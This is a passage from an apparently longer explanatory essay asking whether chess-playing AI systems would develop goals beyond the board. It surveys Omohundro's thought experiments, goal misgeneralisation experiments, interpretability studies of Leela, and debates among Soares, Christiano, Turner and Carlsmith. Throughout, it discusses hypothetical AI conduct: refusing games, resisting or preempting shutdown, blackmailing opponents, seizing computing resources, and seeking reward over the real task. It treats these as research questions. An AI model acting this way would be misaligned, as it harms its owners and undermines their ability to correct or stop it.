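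Designers might try to avoid giving the system a reason to win as many games as possible by rewarding the percentage of games won instead. A planner that won its first game would then have a perfect record, and playing again could lower its percentage but not raise it. It would have a reason to refuse a second game, or to accept only opponents it was certain to beat.

An objective of never losing has a similar flaw. Suppose the planner loses only one game in a thousand. Its chance of getting through 1,000 games without a loss is

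0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

If a chess system's objective is to maximize its chance of never losing, it can guarantee success by playing no games. A planner with this objective would decline every invitation to play, whatever it was offered, because it values only not losing. A program playing Tetris found a similar solution when it paused the game and left it paused.

Such a planner would usually have no reason to resist being switched off by its owner, because a computer that is off cannot lose at chess. Omohundro predicted the opposite for his robot, and the two planners need not differ in ability. But the owner might switch the computer on again and enter it in a tournament, so the planner might prefer to destroy itself, or to make sure that nobody could ever force it to play. If the objective also required it to accept every game it was offered, it could no longer avoid losing by refusing to play,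 and would have the same reasons as before to look for an unfair advantage.

### The robot that doubts its game

Omohundro has argued that even a single game could lead to enormous efforts. Pete's *Could A Chess Computer Take Over The World?* quotes his explanation from *Our Final Invention*, whose author, James Barrat, had asked him how a chess computer could pursue any goal beyond chess. In Omohundro's scenario, a robot has just played its best possible game and is about to switch itself off. Since it cannot switch itself back on, it hesitates and wonders, "Did I really play that game?", because somebody might have tricked it. Unless an instruction forbids this, Omohundro says, it might decide that finding out was worth all the resources of humanity. Pete calls the scenario far-fetched and treats it as a thought experiment.

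The robot should investigate only if the answer could change what it does next. We can write the value of checking as

value of checking = expected score if it checks and then acts − expected score if it acts without checking

Suppose the robot gets one point if it has won at least one real game, and nothing otherwise. It believes there is a one-in-a-million chance that the game it won was fake. If it will never play again, it can only switch itself off, whether the game was real or not. Its expected score is 0.999999 whether or not it checks, so the value of checking is exactly zero. However much it doubts the win, the robot has no reason to use resources on checking, because it can't act on the answer.

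Now suppose it could play another game, which would certainly be real and which it would win 95% of the time. If it checks, and plays again only when the first game turns out to be a fake, its expected score is

0.999999 + 0.000001 × 0.95 = 0.99999995

But the robot would get the same score if it played again without checking, because a second win does no harm if the first one was real. So it has a reason to play another game, but not yet a reason to investigate the nature of reality.

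Omohundro's story works better if the same trickster could also fake the second game. Playing again would then not help, but an investigation might lead the robot to a real opponent, so what it finds would affect what the robot should do. It also matters that shutdown is permanent, because a robot that could be sure of waking up later would lose nothing by switching itself off first.

The scale of the effort depends on how much value the robot loses by using resources. In the example, a successful investigation gains the robot at most one millionth of a game. If the objective deducted one hundredth of a game for each day the robot kept running, the robot would switch itself off at once. If the robot values nothing else, as Omohundro assumes, even one millionth is worth all the resources it can get. The trickster might also have faked the evidence that the robot collects, so the robot could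 go on checking for a very long time. Designers could prevent this by giving the robot the full score as soon as the probability of a real win passes 99.9%, as it already does in this case. They would then have to ensure the robot could not raise that probability by deceiving itself.

### Can the objective stay on the board?

Most of these difficulties come from trying to describe a win in the physical world. An objective defined within the abstract game avoids them, because programmers can write down every possible state. To detect checkmate, a program only has to test whether the king is under attack and whether the player has any legal move. The same few lines of code work for every legal position and would still work if physicists revised their theory of matter.

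Researchers often compare the chess objective with that of producing as much diamond as possible, which nobody yet knows how to specify reliably. A diamond has a clear definition, as carbon atoms each bonded to four others in a repeating pattern, but the machine has to find those atoms in its own world model. If it learned the model from video, the model may consist of millions of numbers, none of them labelled "carbon". If a designer instead told it to maximise the diamonds visible to its cameras, it might show the cameras pictures of diamonds rather than make any. Even if someone identified the numbers that represent carbon, the machine might later adopt a better theory of physics that did not divide matter into atoms in the same way, and the designer's definition would no longer refer to anything in the model.

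Winning a real game of chess, like making diamonds, is harder to define than checkmate. Besides coding the rule for checkmate, the designer has to specify what counts as an opponent, whether a frightened grandmaster counts as playing, and whether a game on a hacked server is still a game. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* gives the simulated chessboard as an example of an artificially defined environment, and warns that once systems leave such environments, people have very little chance of specifying their objectives completely and correctly.

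Russell's condition for using a fixed objective safely is that people can specify everything they care about within the machine's scope of action. A program that can only move chess pieces meets this condition fairly easily. If somebody gives the same program an email account without changing its checkmate code, it fails the condition, because the objective covers nothing that people care about in connection with email.

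Designers could still keep a capable planner's objective confined to the board by restricting which options it compares. When the Leela engines choose a move m, they take account of P(r | m), the probability that the opponent gives reply r. For our planner this becomes P(r | m, e), where e is everything else it could do, including sending messages, because a threat affects how a person plays. If the planner looks for the best m and e together, it will discover blackmail. If its designers hold e fixed at "do nothing else" and let it choose only m, it can use what it knows about people to set traps on the board, but it cannot select a threat. It may still influence people through its moves, as in the AlphaGo++ case, where the moves carry a message.

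Russell and Norvig prefer a machine that is uncertain about what people want. Suppose our planner tries to satisfy its owner and assigns a 5% chance to the owner finding blackmail as bad as losing 100 games. Blackmail would raise the planner's expected score by 0.4 of a game, but the expected harm to the owner is equivalent to losing 5 games, so the planner rejects it or asks the owner first. For similar reasons, they say, a machine has a positive incentive to let people switch it off if and only if it is uncertain about their objective. The incentive should weaken as the planner learns what its owner wants. This may not matter much if it has learned correctly, but a planner that is confident and wrong no longer has this reason to listen to its owner.

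In *Human Compatible*, Russell also considers reading a request as a preference that holds all else being equal. A robot asked for coffee should then fetch some if it can do so without changing anything else. The corresponding request to our planner would be to win without changing anything except the game. This excludes blackmail and stealing computers. Taken literally, it also excludes using electricity or taking up the grandmaster's time, so the planner would still have to learn which changes its owner minds.

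Existing game-playing systems may not maximise the objectives people ascribe to them. Russell doubts, for example, that AlphaGo's purpose is to win at Go. Near the end of a game, AlphaGo takes a winning move if there is one. But when it calculates that its opponent can win whatever AlphaGo plays, it chooses moves more or less at random. In other positions, where the best move is too hard to calculate, it sometimes makes a mistake and loses. Russell suggests that a machine whose only purpose was to give its opponent an exciting game might behave identically.

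AlphaGo's random moves in lost positions are less puzzling if its objective is the result of the abstract game, because all moves then count the same, as they did for the lone king on h7. A system whose objective was to beat this particular opponent would set a trap. Finding positions where the only winning move is dull would test the comparison with the exciting machine. AlphaGo's mistakes are harder to interpret because they could come from a different objective or just from limited ability.

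Russell describes AlphaGo as the product of an imperfect training process that rewarded winning. He accepts that imagining a robot with a stated purpose can help us see how events might unfold, but he does not think it can lead to theorems about real machines. The same limit applies to our planner, which maximises physical wins or the number in its register only because we stipulated that it does.

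## Would a network trained only to win games acquire wider goals?

Nobody can specify a neural network's goal the way we specified the planner's. Designers choose only a training objective, and several goals could earn the network the same score on it.

### Goals that agree on every training game

Suppose a network has trained by self-play until it rarely misses a win. It might be trying to win, to get a high number in its reward register, or to reach positions of a certain kind, such as those where the enemy king has no safe square. In nearly every game, the same moves serve all three goals, because checkmate wins the game, puts a 1 in the register and leaves the enemy king without a safe square. If the network plays only games like these, we cannot tell from its results which goal it has, and nothing in its training favours one over another.

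Two of these goals, winning and shutting in the enemy king, lead to different moves in the earlier position with Black's lone king, once the king has gone to h8. Moving the white queen to f7 shuts the king in, but the game is then a draw by stalemate. A network that aimed to shut in the king would play the move anyway.

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) call an unintended goal of this sort a proxy goal and each training situation a level. A level fails to distinguish the proxy from the true goal if every best way of pursuing the proxy is also a best way of pursuing the true goal. Suppose that scores run from 0 to 1, distinguishing levels make up at most a share ε of training, and training stops once the average score is within ε of the best possible. They prove that a policy that pursues the proxy on every level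 can meet this stopping condition.

For example, suppose one training game in a thousand reaches the stalemate trap, and a network passes training if its average shortfall is at most 0.001 points per game. A network that aims at shut-in kings loses half a point in each game that reaches the trap, or 0.0005 points per game on average, so it passes. On a set of exercises where nine in ten contain the trap, the same network falls short by 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 points per exercise. The theorem establishes only that training could produce such a network. Whether training would actually do so depends on which goals the network learns most easily.

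Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose choosing training levels by regret, which is the best possible score on a level minus the network's score. A trainer who kept looking for high-regret positions would soon find the stalemate trap. In theory, a network whose highest regret is within ε of the smallest achievable will also be within ε of the best score on any mixture of the available levels. In their experiments with simple grid worlds, training by regret was more reliable than ordinary training, though it did not always work.

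This method can correct a mistaken preference for shut-in kings, but it cannot distinguish the goal of winning from the goal of raising the number in the register, because every win raises the number and nothing else does as long as the scoring program works. The trainer would have to add games in which the register was wrong and find another reliable way to reward the real wins. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a similar result for systems that learn from an evaluator's feedback. Such a system may learn to imitate the evaluator instead of reporting honestly, even if the evaluator made no mistakes during training.

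### Does reward become the goal?

In a simple form of reinforcement learning, the network plays a game, and training then applies this rule to each of its moves:

change in θ = step size × reward × direction that makes the move more likely

Training makes the network more likely to repeat its moves after a win (a reward of +1) and less likely after a loss (−1). The reward sets only the size and sign of this change. The network does not receive the reward as an input and can play without it after training.

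Alex Turner, one of the researchers behind the 2021 shutdown theorems, argued from this that reward shapes a network without becoming its goal. If someone trains a robot to tidy up by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin, the button strengthens the habits the robot is using at those moments, such as recognising rubbish and picking it up. It does not strengthen a plan to get the button pressed unless the robot already had one. A robot that aimed at tidiness and later worked out what the button does could predict that pressing it would train it to press buttons and leave rubbish on the floor, so it would leave the button alone.

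Turner argues that selecting for whatever earns reward need not eventually produce systems that seek reward, because training selects equally for whatever goes along with reward. If the target is the only red object in every level, training selects for reaching red objects as strongly as for seeking reward. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but most people care more about food and love than about having as many children as possible. Some learning algorithms are proven to find the policy with the most reward, but the proofs assume that the algorithm tries every action in every situation, and Turner points out that a real system doing this would soon destroy itself.

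The online discussion *when is reward ever the optimization target* cites a reply from the writer Gwern, who argued that reward is the goal for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. Turner had limited his argument to algorithms like the one above, which do not plan with a model of the world. A system that predicts the reward from each plan and picks the plan with the highest predicted reward aims at reward in a straightforward sense.

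Long and varied training might also push other systems toward seeking reward. An aim such as reaching red objects earns no reward in a task where the target is blue. The more tasks a system trains on, the more of these proxies fail somewhere, while aiming at reward works in every task. Turner accepted that a broad curriculum might strengthen reward-seeking in this way. He has since become less sceptical that language models could come to seek reward, because they learn about reward from text before they receive any, and training could strengthen their existing thoughts about it. He still predicts that ordinary training will not make them reliably prefer a higher reward to a finished task.

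AlphaZero plans, but its search never compares making a move with changing the register. It also has only one task at a time, so the argument from variety hardly applies to it. Turner's test for a reward-seeking system is to offer it a choice between reward without a finished task and a finished task without reward. A chess network would have to choose between losing with a 1 in the register and winning with a 0. Nobody can offer it this choice, because it receives the same board whether or not the register is working.

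### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reported the first experiments showing goal misgeneralisation, in which a trained system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. The best-known experiment used CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent gets 10 points for reaching the coin and no points for anything else. A program generates the levels, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising a few routes.

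During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The researchers then put it in random places. The agent still ran and jumped well, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

The agent might have learned to run to the right or to reach the wall, since both had always led to the coin. To find out which, the researchers made the wall passable, and the agent went straight through it all 114 times it got there. The system also had a critic, which forecasts future reward much as AlphaZero's v forecasts the result of a game. The critic's forecast was highest just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. Two parts of one system had therefore learned different proxies for the coin from the same reward.

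Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the result and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent called ACE that learned to go for the coin by continuing to train in the new levels, without any reward there. The proxy was harder to remove in another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, in which a mouse had always found its cheese in the top right corner of a maze. The mouse kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese could appear anywhere in quite a large area.

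Their experiment with keys and chests is a better parallel to Omohundro's robot, because collecting keys began as a means and became a goal of its own. The agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and opening a chest used up a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, yet the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it even tried to reach the keys shown in its own inventory at the top of the screen.

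Captured pieces could have the same role for a chess network as the keys, so it might keep taking pawns when it should be giving checkmate. It could come to value computing power in the same way only if it could get more of it during training and won more games as a result, as in the story of the program that crowds others out of memory.

These experiments involved a few agents and a few hand-picked tests. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, looked for general patterns by training 108 agents to reach objects in mazes. Each object had a colour and a shape, such as a red cross. Some agents trained on one object and others on two, one after the other. The researchers then put 276 pairs of objects in new mazes and recorded which object each agent reached first.

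Training had not required the agents to have consistent preferences between objects. Yet Brown and Young gave each object a score, using the same method as chess ratings, and could predict an agent's more frequent choice in 89.73% of the pairs they had held back, compared with 50% for guessing. Preferences from the first stage of training often survived the second, even when the new target did not share the features the agent had learned to prefer. AlphaZero's network starts from random numbers, so it has no earlier goals to carry over, whereas a language model trained to play chess has already learned a great deal.

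Brown and Young's agents usually favoured shape over colour. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on yellow lines, and it favoured colour, choosing a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. The reward in each experiment was compatible with either preference, so the one an agent acquired must have depended on other things, such as the design of the network and how the objects looked on the screen.

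### What researchers have found inside Leela

The network in Leela Chess Zero has a Lichess rating above 2600 even when it plays without search. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, investigated whether it works out what will happen next or just recognises useful patterns. The network has 15 layers, each of which updates a list of numbers for every one of the 64 squares. The researchers started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and kept about 22,500 that this network solved but a weaker version did not.

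In one puzzle, White puts a knight on g6, a pawn has to take it, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, its information about h4 should affect whether it plays the knight move. The researchers ran the network on a slightly altered position and copied its numbers for h4 from that run into its calculation for the original puzzle. They did the same for every puzzle, using the square where the player's second move would land. Doing this in the tenth layer lowered the log odds of the correct first move, log(p/(1 − p)), by 1.88 on average, which is enough to turn a probability of 50% into 13%. They also tested the other squares, except the one where the first move lands and the one changed in the altered position. The most sensitive of these in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

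A component in the twelfth layer seems to carry this information back to the square of the first move. It contains 4,096 numbers, one for each pair of squares, which control how much information passes between them. Zeroing the single number that links the two moves lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, a much larger effect than removing the other 4,095 together. Jenner and colleagues also trained a simple program, called a probe, to read the network's internal numbers. It predicted the destination of the player's second move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% when it read a network with random numbers.

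This is good evidence that the network looks ahead in some difficult positions, though nobody programmed it to. It learned to predict the results of searches by an earlier version of Leela, and looking ahead would have helped it do so. However, the puzzles are not typical of chess, and Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares several lines of play.

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) studied 609 puzzles in which the network did not clearly favor either of two good moves. Disrupting its information about a later move in one line often made it more likely to choose the other line, as one would expect if it was comparing the two. Cruz also found in the network faint traces of the player's fourth move, seven half-moves into the line, but could not tell whether the network was truly planning or doing sophisticated pattern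 matching.

Even when the network finds the right move, it may not play it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the network would choose if it stopped after each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, the correct move ranked first in a middle layer but not in the final output. Most of these moves involved a sacrifice, and in 68.3% of cases the network replaced them with a quiet move. Its look-ahead was working normally. In 97% of the puzzles, the part of the network that forecasts results gave the correct move a better chance of winning than the move the network chose.

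The researchers suspected that a general preference for safe play was overriding the calculation. When they adjusted the network's internal numbers to make it respond less to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles. They also ran the kind of search that produces Leela's training data, which put an average of 93.1% of its visits on the correct move. So if these positions had come up in training, the network would have been trained toward the correct move.

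As in CoinRun, a habit that usually helps had carried over to situations where it does harm, and two parts of the system conflicted. The evidence that Leela has a goal of playing safe is weaker, because the researchers did not show it finding other routes to safety when one was blocked. This preference for safety concerns kings and threats on the board, and neither it nor the look-ahead involves anything outside the game.

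### Learning chess from other people's games

A network that learns from records of human games can learn more than one that plays itself. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained small language models on 16 million games from Lichess. The models received each game as a string of characters, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", with no rules or picture of the board, and learned to predict the next character. The larger model made legal moves 99.8% of the time and won 64% of its games against Stockfish's weakest setting, which is rated roughly 1300.

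To find out whether the model kept track of the pieces, Karvonen trained probes to read the contents of each square from its internal numbers. They were right 99.6% of the time. Probes on a network with random weights still reached 74.7%, because many squares are easy to guess. He then erased a piece from the model's internal board without changing the text of the game. If the model used that board to choose its moves, it should stop moving the missing piece. The share of its moves that would be legal without the piece rose from 40.5% to 92%.

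*Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) had already suggested chess for experiments of this kind, because researchers always know the true position and can compare the model's predictions with it. Strong and weak players choose different moves, so a model can also predict the next move better if it has some idea of the players' skill. Karvonen's probe could tell players rated below 1550 from those above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for a random network.

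Karvonen also found that he could change how well the model played by adjusting its internal estimate of the players' skill. After twenty random opening moves, the larger model won only 16.7% of its games. This may be because such an opening looks like beginners' play, and the model was predicting how beginners would continue. When he raised the skill estimate, it won 43.2%. The model had been capable of better moves, but its objective was to predict the game's text, and winning helped only to the extent that the players in its training data tended to win.

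Text about chess can therefore teach a network about people. If the records also included the clock, representing how much time each player had left would help the model predict moves, since players in a hurry make more mistakes. But a network can estimate an opponent's skill or remaining time without aiming to change either. Karvonen's model uses its estimate of skill to choose the next character, and his experiments give no sign that it tries to make anyone play better or worse.

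### What self-play leaves out

In ordinary self-play, almost nothing rewards a network for learning about the outside world. Let s be the position and game history that the network receives, let z be the result of the game, and let w be some fact about the world, such as whether the owner is about to turn off the computer. Unless w affects the games that count towards training,

P(z | s, w) = P(z | s)

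Given s, w would not improve the network's forecast of the result. It would not help the network predict the search's choice of moves either, since AlphaZero ran the same number of simulations for each move in training. Any part of the network devoted to w would increase the penalty on the size of its parameters, c‖θ‖², without reducing the rest of the training loss. Even estimating skill is less useful than in Karvonen's data, because the opponent is always a copy of the same network.

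None of the studies of Leela or of Karvonen's models looked for an aim outside the game, so the fact that they reported none is not much evidence. The network's inputs and training rewards are better evidence. In self-play, a network that aimed to win and keep its computer running would earn the same reward as one that aimed only to win, but a network that receives only the board cannot respond to a threat to the computer.

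The owner could add an input that showed when the computer's battery was low. The trained network would have no useful response to it, because a battery warning doesn't resemble anything on a chessboard. It would acquire one only by playing more games in which the battery affected the result. Brown and Young's agents did have preferences about green objects, which they had never seen in training, but a green cross has the same shape as a red one. Before anyone rewards a language model for winning a game, it has already been trained on text about batteries and about people who switch off computers.

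## Does greater general ability bring wider goals with it?

A network trained only by playing chess against itself has no use for facts about batteries, but a language model has learned many of them before it plays chess. Having such facts is different from having the goal of keeping a computer running. Some researchers think that enough ability of the right kind leads a system to develop goals. If so, a chess-playing system with broad abilities might develop goals that nobody intended.

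### Getting past obstacles

Nate Soares, who wrote the essay about the blender that fetches its own apples, argued in 2023 that greater general ability does bring wider goals. AI systems at the time did badly at long projects, such as novel feats of engineering or a series of books with a lot of foreshadowing, and they showed little sign of wanting anything. Soares claimed that these were more or less the same fact.

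1. A long project takes place in a large and complicated world, most of which the system cannot observe.
2. Obstacles will therefore come up that nobody foresaw.
3. Nobody can write down a response to all of them beforehand, so the system has to work out its responses as it goes.
4. To finish the project, it has to return to the same target after each obstacle.
5. A system that reaches one outcome from many starting points, despite many kinds of obstacle, wants that outcome in a behavioural sense.

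He concluded that systems which become good at long projects will also come to want things.

Soares had illustrated the third step with a scientist's experiments. Suppose a project needs twenty experiments, each with ten possible results. A complete plan would have to cover 10²⁰ sequences of results, but someone who stops to think after each experiment has to interpret only twenty results. Chess is similar, he noted, because no program can list at the start of a game every move it will play, so it has to run again in each new position.

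The fourth step is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose a system can get past any obstacle, but each one has a 5% chance of diverting it to some other target. In a short project with two obstacles, it still finishes about 90% of the time. With fifty obstacles, the figure is

0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08

The fifth step is a definition, and Soares thought it made his conclusion almost a tautology. He accepted that a chess program already wants checkmate to some extent, since it steers towards checkmate however its opponent plays. He thought the wants of a system that could run an engineering project differed from this only in degree.

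Soares also claimed, with less argument, that the target a system keeps returning to need not be the one its designers trained it on or asked for. Like Turner, he pointed to human evolution, which produced people who use birth control. A system with the wrong target that was very good at removing obstacles might treat an attempt to shut it down as another obstacle. Omohundro reached the same conclusion by comparing expected utilities, whereas Soares assumed only that the system was generally good at getting things done.

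### The overturned board

One reader found it odd that Soares had mentioned chess, because a chess program makes excellent long-term plans but does nothing if someone overturns the board, swaps the pieces mid-game or refuses to carry out its moves. The reader argued that if the program counts as wanting to win, we can't predict from a system's wants how it will behave in the real world. If it doesn't count as wanting to win, then a system can plan far ahead without wanting anything.

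A chess program is persistent only within definite limits, which this dilemma overlooks by treating wanting as all or nothing. If its opponent makes an unexpected move, the program finds another way to win. If someone replaces its rook with a knight, it looks for the best move in the new position and doesn't try to get the rook back. If someone overturns the board, it may receive no position. We can say that it wants to win against any sequence of legal moves, as long as we don't use this to predict anything else about its behavior. The reader was right that such a want gives no reason to fear the program.

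It is less clear that the program is a counterexample to Soares's claim. Another participant in the discussion thought that wanting and long-term success go together only when success depends on dealing with much of the world's complexity. A chess game may last a hundred moves, but every obstacle in it is a legal reply, and the programmers know all the rules for those replies. An engineering project could run into a bankrupt supplier, a cracked weld and a change in the law. Searching over legal moves would not help with any of these, so an engine's success at chess does not show that a system could complete such a project without wanting to. Limiting the claim this way also means that Soares can no longer use the engine's skill as evidence for it.

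Another commenter attributed the engine's indifference to its training. Its inputs and outputs limit what it can learn and come to value, and nothing in its training rewards it for understanding its situation. The commenter contrasted it with a model that is trained on all the data humanity has, can output any text, and is then trained extremely hard never to lose at chess. That model could avoid losing by acting in the world as well as by playing good moves.

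The reader who had raised the overturned board expected the result to be an ordinary language model that was also very good at chess, unless its trainers deliberately rewarded it for things like threatening opponents. The commenter conceded that the example was poor, since the model could avoid losing by refusing to play, but still thought that extreme training on a distant reward would produce strategies its designers had not considered. They disagreed about what the training would let the model try. If the model can submit only moves, no amount of training will reward it for making threats.

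### Advice and wanting

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, objected that a system can be good at answering the question "Which action would maximise the expected amount of X?" without wanting X. We can write what such a system does as

answer(X) = the action with the highest expected amount of X

The person asking the question supplies the goal, X. Christiano would test whether the system has a goal of its own by asking about Y instead and checking whether it still pursues X. People do something similar when they analyse a game with a chess engine, asking for White's best move and then for Black's. The engine advises both sides equally well, whereas a system whose goal was for White to win would give Black worse moves.

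Soares argued that even an adviser would have to keep reasoning during a long project, because the complete plan is too large to hand over at the start. But someone can ask the adviser again each time something happens. A person who copies a chess engine's recommendation on every move will beat almost anyone, even though the engine could give each answer without any record of the previous ones.

Designers can also avoid training a system on the final outcome. One participant imagined an AI that works on a six-month project while a person rates each hour of its work by how much it seems to help. If this system came to want anything, it would more likely want a good hourly rating than a finished project. The participant suggested that companies can similarly pursue long-term plans through employees who are not pursuing those plans themselves. Someone replied that the employees do want to satisfy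 their bosses. That is true, but an employee who cares only about this week's review has little reason to secure the building's electricity for the next ten years. The method's main weakness is that hourly ratings may produce much worse work than training on results.

Soares's defenders applied his definition of wanting to the whole system, not just the language model. A model, a program that repeatedly prompts it for the next step and the tools that carry out its answers can together steer towards an outcome and get around obstacles, so by Soares's definition the system wants that outcome. Christiano agreed that such systems behave this way, but replied that their owners can change what they want by changing the instructions, while arguments about the danger of AI depend on wants that people cannot control or test for. He accused Soares of establishing the first kind of wanting by definition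 and then drawing conclusions about the second. A defender answered that Soares had claimed only that ability goes with wanting, and that whether people can see and control the wants is a separate question.

Suppose an owner tells an agent to win an online chess tournament. Over the next day it reconnects after a network failure, asks the organisers to correct a wrong result and changes its openings to suit each opponent. It wants to win, in Soares's sense of "want". The owner then tells it to withdraw. If it withdraws, its persistence was a way of following instructions. If it keeps playing, it has begun to resemble Omohundro's robot. We could not have predicted which it would do from its behaviour on the first day.

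Christiano also expected more capable systems to want things, but for a different reason. He thought that a system that earns high reward in a wide variety of situations is likely to want reward, or something that has consistently accompanied it. Turner partly accepted this argument from varied training. It gives a reason to expect wider goals in general systems, even if each of their tasks is short, but not in a program that only plays chess.

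The two sides found it hard to agree on a test. A sceptic gave a 70% chance that by December 2025 an AI could write novels that blind judges preferred, at least half the time, to a random novel from an American bookshop. If that happened, the sceptic was 85% confident that a system could do it while remaining about as much of a tool as GPT-4, the OpenAI model of 2023. The two sides never agreed on how to measure how tool-like a system is, so an AI that wrote such novels would not have settled their disagreement.

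There is some preliminary evidence for one part of Soares's argument, the claim that agents succeed by adapting to obstacles. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2025) proposes that success on long tasks depends on simpler abilities such as persistence and adaptability. It compares agents' scores on small tests of these abilities with their results on SWE-bench, a set of programming problems. A test of adaptability had a correlation of 0.95 with SWE-bench, and three other tests had correlations above 0.8. But an agent that adapted equally well to any target, and dropped it on request, could get the same scores.

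### Planning on and off the board

Soares's argument concerns systems that both plan well and understand the world they plan in. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, treats these as separate properties. He calls a system an agentic planner if it has objectives, uses a model of the world to plan how to achieve them, and carries out those plans. AlphaZero qualifies, as does MuZero, a later DeepMind program that learns its own model of a game. Carlsmith does not require the model to cover any particular amount of the world, so a model of a chessboard is enough. Thermostats, forest fires and robots that twitch at random do not qualify, because nothing they do comes close to using a model to plan for an outcome.

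Carlsmith counts a language model that writes an excellent business plan as an agentic planner only if it produces the plan to promote its own objectives, not merely because its prompt calls for one. This is close to Christiano's distinction. A system that can only answer questions is still an agentic planner if it chooses its answers for their effects.

Carlsmith calls a planner strategically aware if its models represent, with reasonable accuracy, the effects of gaining and keeping power over people and the real world. Such a planner could predict about as well as a person what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off, and it would use the same models to plan. AlphaGo is not strategically aware because its models cover only the Go board.

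AlphaZero plans without knowing anything about power switches, and a language model could describe them accurately without using that knowledge in any plan of its own. Omohundro's chess robot would need both the ability to plan and knowledge of power switches to resist being turned off.

Whether anyone would build a chess player with both planning and strategic awareness depends partly on cost. Carlsmith expects developers to have reasons to combine the two, since many valuable tasks seem to benefit from both, and a system that has both may turn out to be the most efficient way to do them. He also notes that specialised systems have less need of either, and that tasks such as translation seem to require neither. Self-play has shown that chess requires planning but not strategic awareness, so someone who wanted only a chess champion would have no reason to pay for a model of the world. But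 a company that wanted an assistant to run its business might end up with a strategically aware planner that also played chess.

### Chess by shortcut

In 1973 the computer scientist Allen Newell listed what chess involves in people, including planning, perception, memory, redefining the situation and several kinds of learning. Researchers once expected that a machine would have to reproduce these general abilities to beat the best human players.

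Deep Blue beat Kasparov, the world's best chess player, in 1997 without most of the general abilities people use to learn the game. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) writes that Deep Blue's builders had learned how to make a chess program, and that neither this knowledge nor the program carried over to anything except similar board games. He sees no clear path from chess to general ability, because a machine can play chess well by "radical shortcuts" that have nothing to do with how people think.

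According to Chollet, designers can make a system skilled at a single task by building in knowledge, as Deep Blue's designers did, or by providing enormous amounts of practice. He imagines a program that stores situations together with a good action for each. In a new situation, it finds the most similar stored one and repeats that action. With enough stored situations, it could master any video game. A chess version would get stronger as it stored more positions, but even a trillion of them would not enable it to read the rules of another game and start playing.

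The same can be true of neural networks. OpenAI Five, a system for the team video game Dota 2, beat top players after the equivalent of 45,000 years of practice. But when OpenAI let the public play against it, within days players who were not champions found strategies that reliably beat it. It had also learned only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of its more than 100 characters.

We can usually infer that a strong human chess player is intelligent, because nobody is born knowing how to play, but we cannot infer the same about a program from its rating. So even if general ability does bring wider goals, a rise in an engine's rating from 3,000 to 3,700 gives us no reason to think that the engine has acquired general ability or wider goals.

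Chollet's view of neural networks is out of date. He thought the networks of 2019 could handle only situations close to their training data, and he designed a set of visual puzzles, called ARC, to measure a broader ability. Later systems have scored far higher on the first version of ARC than 2019 systems did. His argument about chess still holds, because it depends on what chess requires, not on what networks can do. But it offers little reassurance about a language model that has broad abilities before it learns chess. Designers can leave general knowledge out of a chess engine because the game does not need it, whereas a language model already has that knowledge, and practice at chess need not remove it.

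### A chess player that could question chess

Philosophers disagree about whether a system with very broad abilities would keep the goal of winning at chess. In 2012 Bostrom stated the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning one pursued for its own sake. On this view, a machine far more intelligent than any person could have winning at chess as its only final goal.

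Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, doubt that a machine could be both as dangerous and as single-minded as Omohundro's robot. They distinguish instrumental intelligence, which finds ways to reach a given goal, from human-like general intelligence. A real chess program has plenty of instrumental intelligence, but its frame of reference is an eight-by-eight board, and they ask how it could ever consider anything beyond the board. Omohundro's robot does this when it considers its electricity supply or its opponents' psychology.

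Müller and Cannon see the ability to move between narrower and wider frames as a feature of general intelligence. An adult playing chess with a young child may realise that the point is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win. A player may also feel obliged to abandon a game because something more important has come up. If a machine can widen its frame far enough to think about electricity, Müller and Cannon see no reason why it couldn't also ask whether winning at chess is worth so much trouble. In their view, only a machine that can think beyond chess could pose an existential threat, and such a machine could also question its goal.

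Müller and Cannon imagine a greatly improved AlphaGo. People who fear such a machine suppose that it could think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, and could realise that it will not win if someone turns it off. They also suppose that it could never conclude that winning by better play is more honourable than winning by bribery, or that some things matter more than Go. Müller and Cannon consider this limit on its reasoning arbitrary. They still think that a machine with only instrumental intelligence could cause great damage if people designed or used it badly.

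Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that being able to reflect on a goal doesn't in itself give a machine a reason to change it. He agrees that a superintelligent machine could question its final goal, and thinks it sometimes would. But it would need a standard for judging whether another goal was better, and its standard would be the goal it already has, which is why Omohundro's robot turned down checkers.

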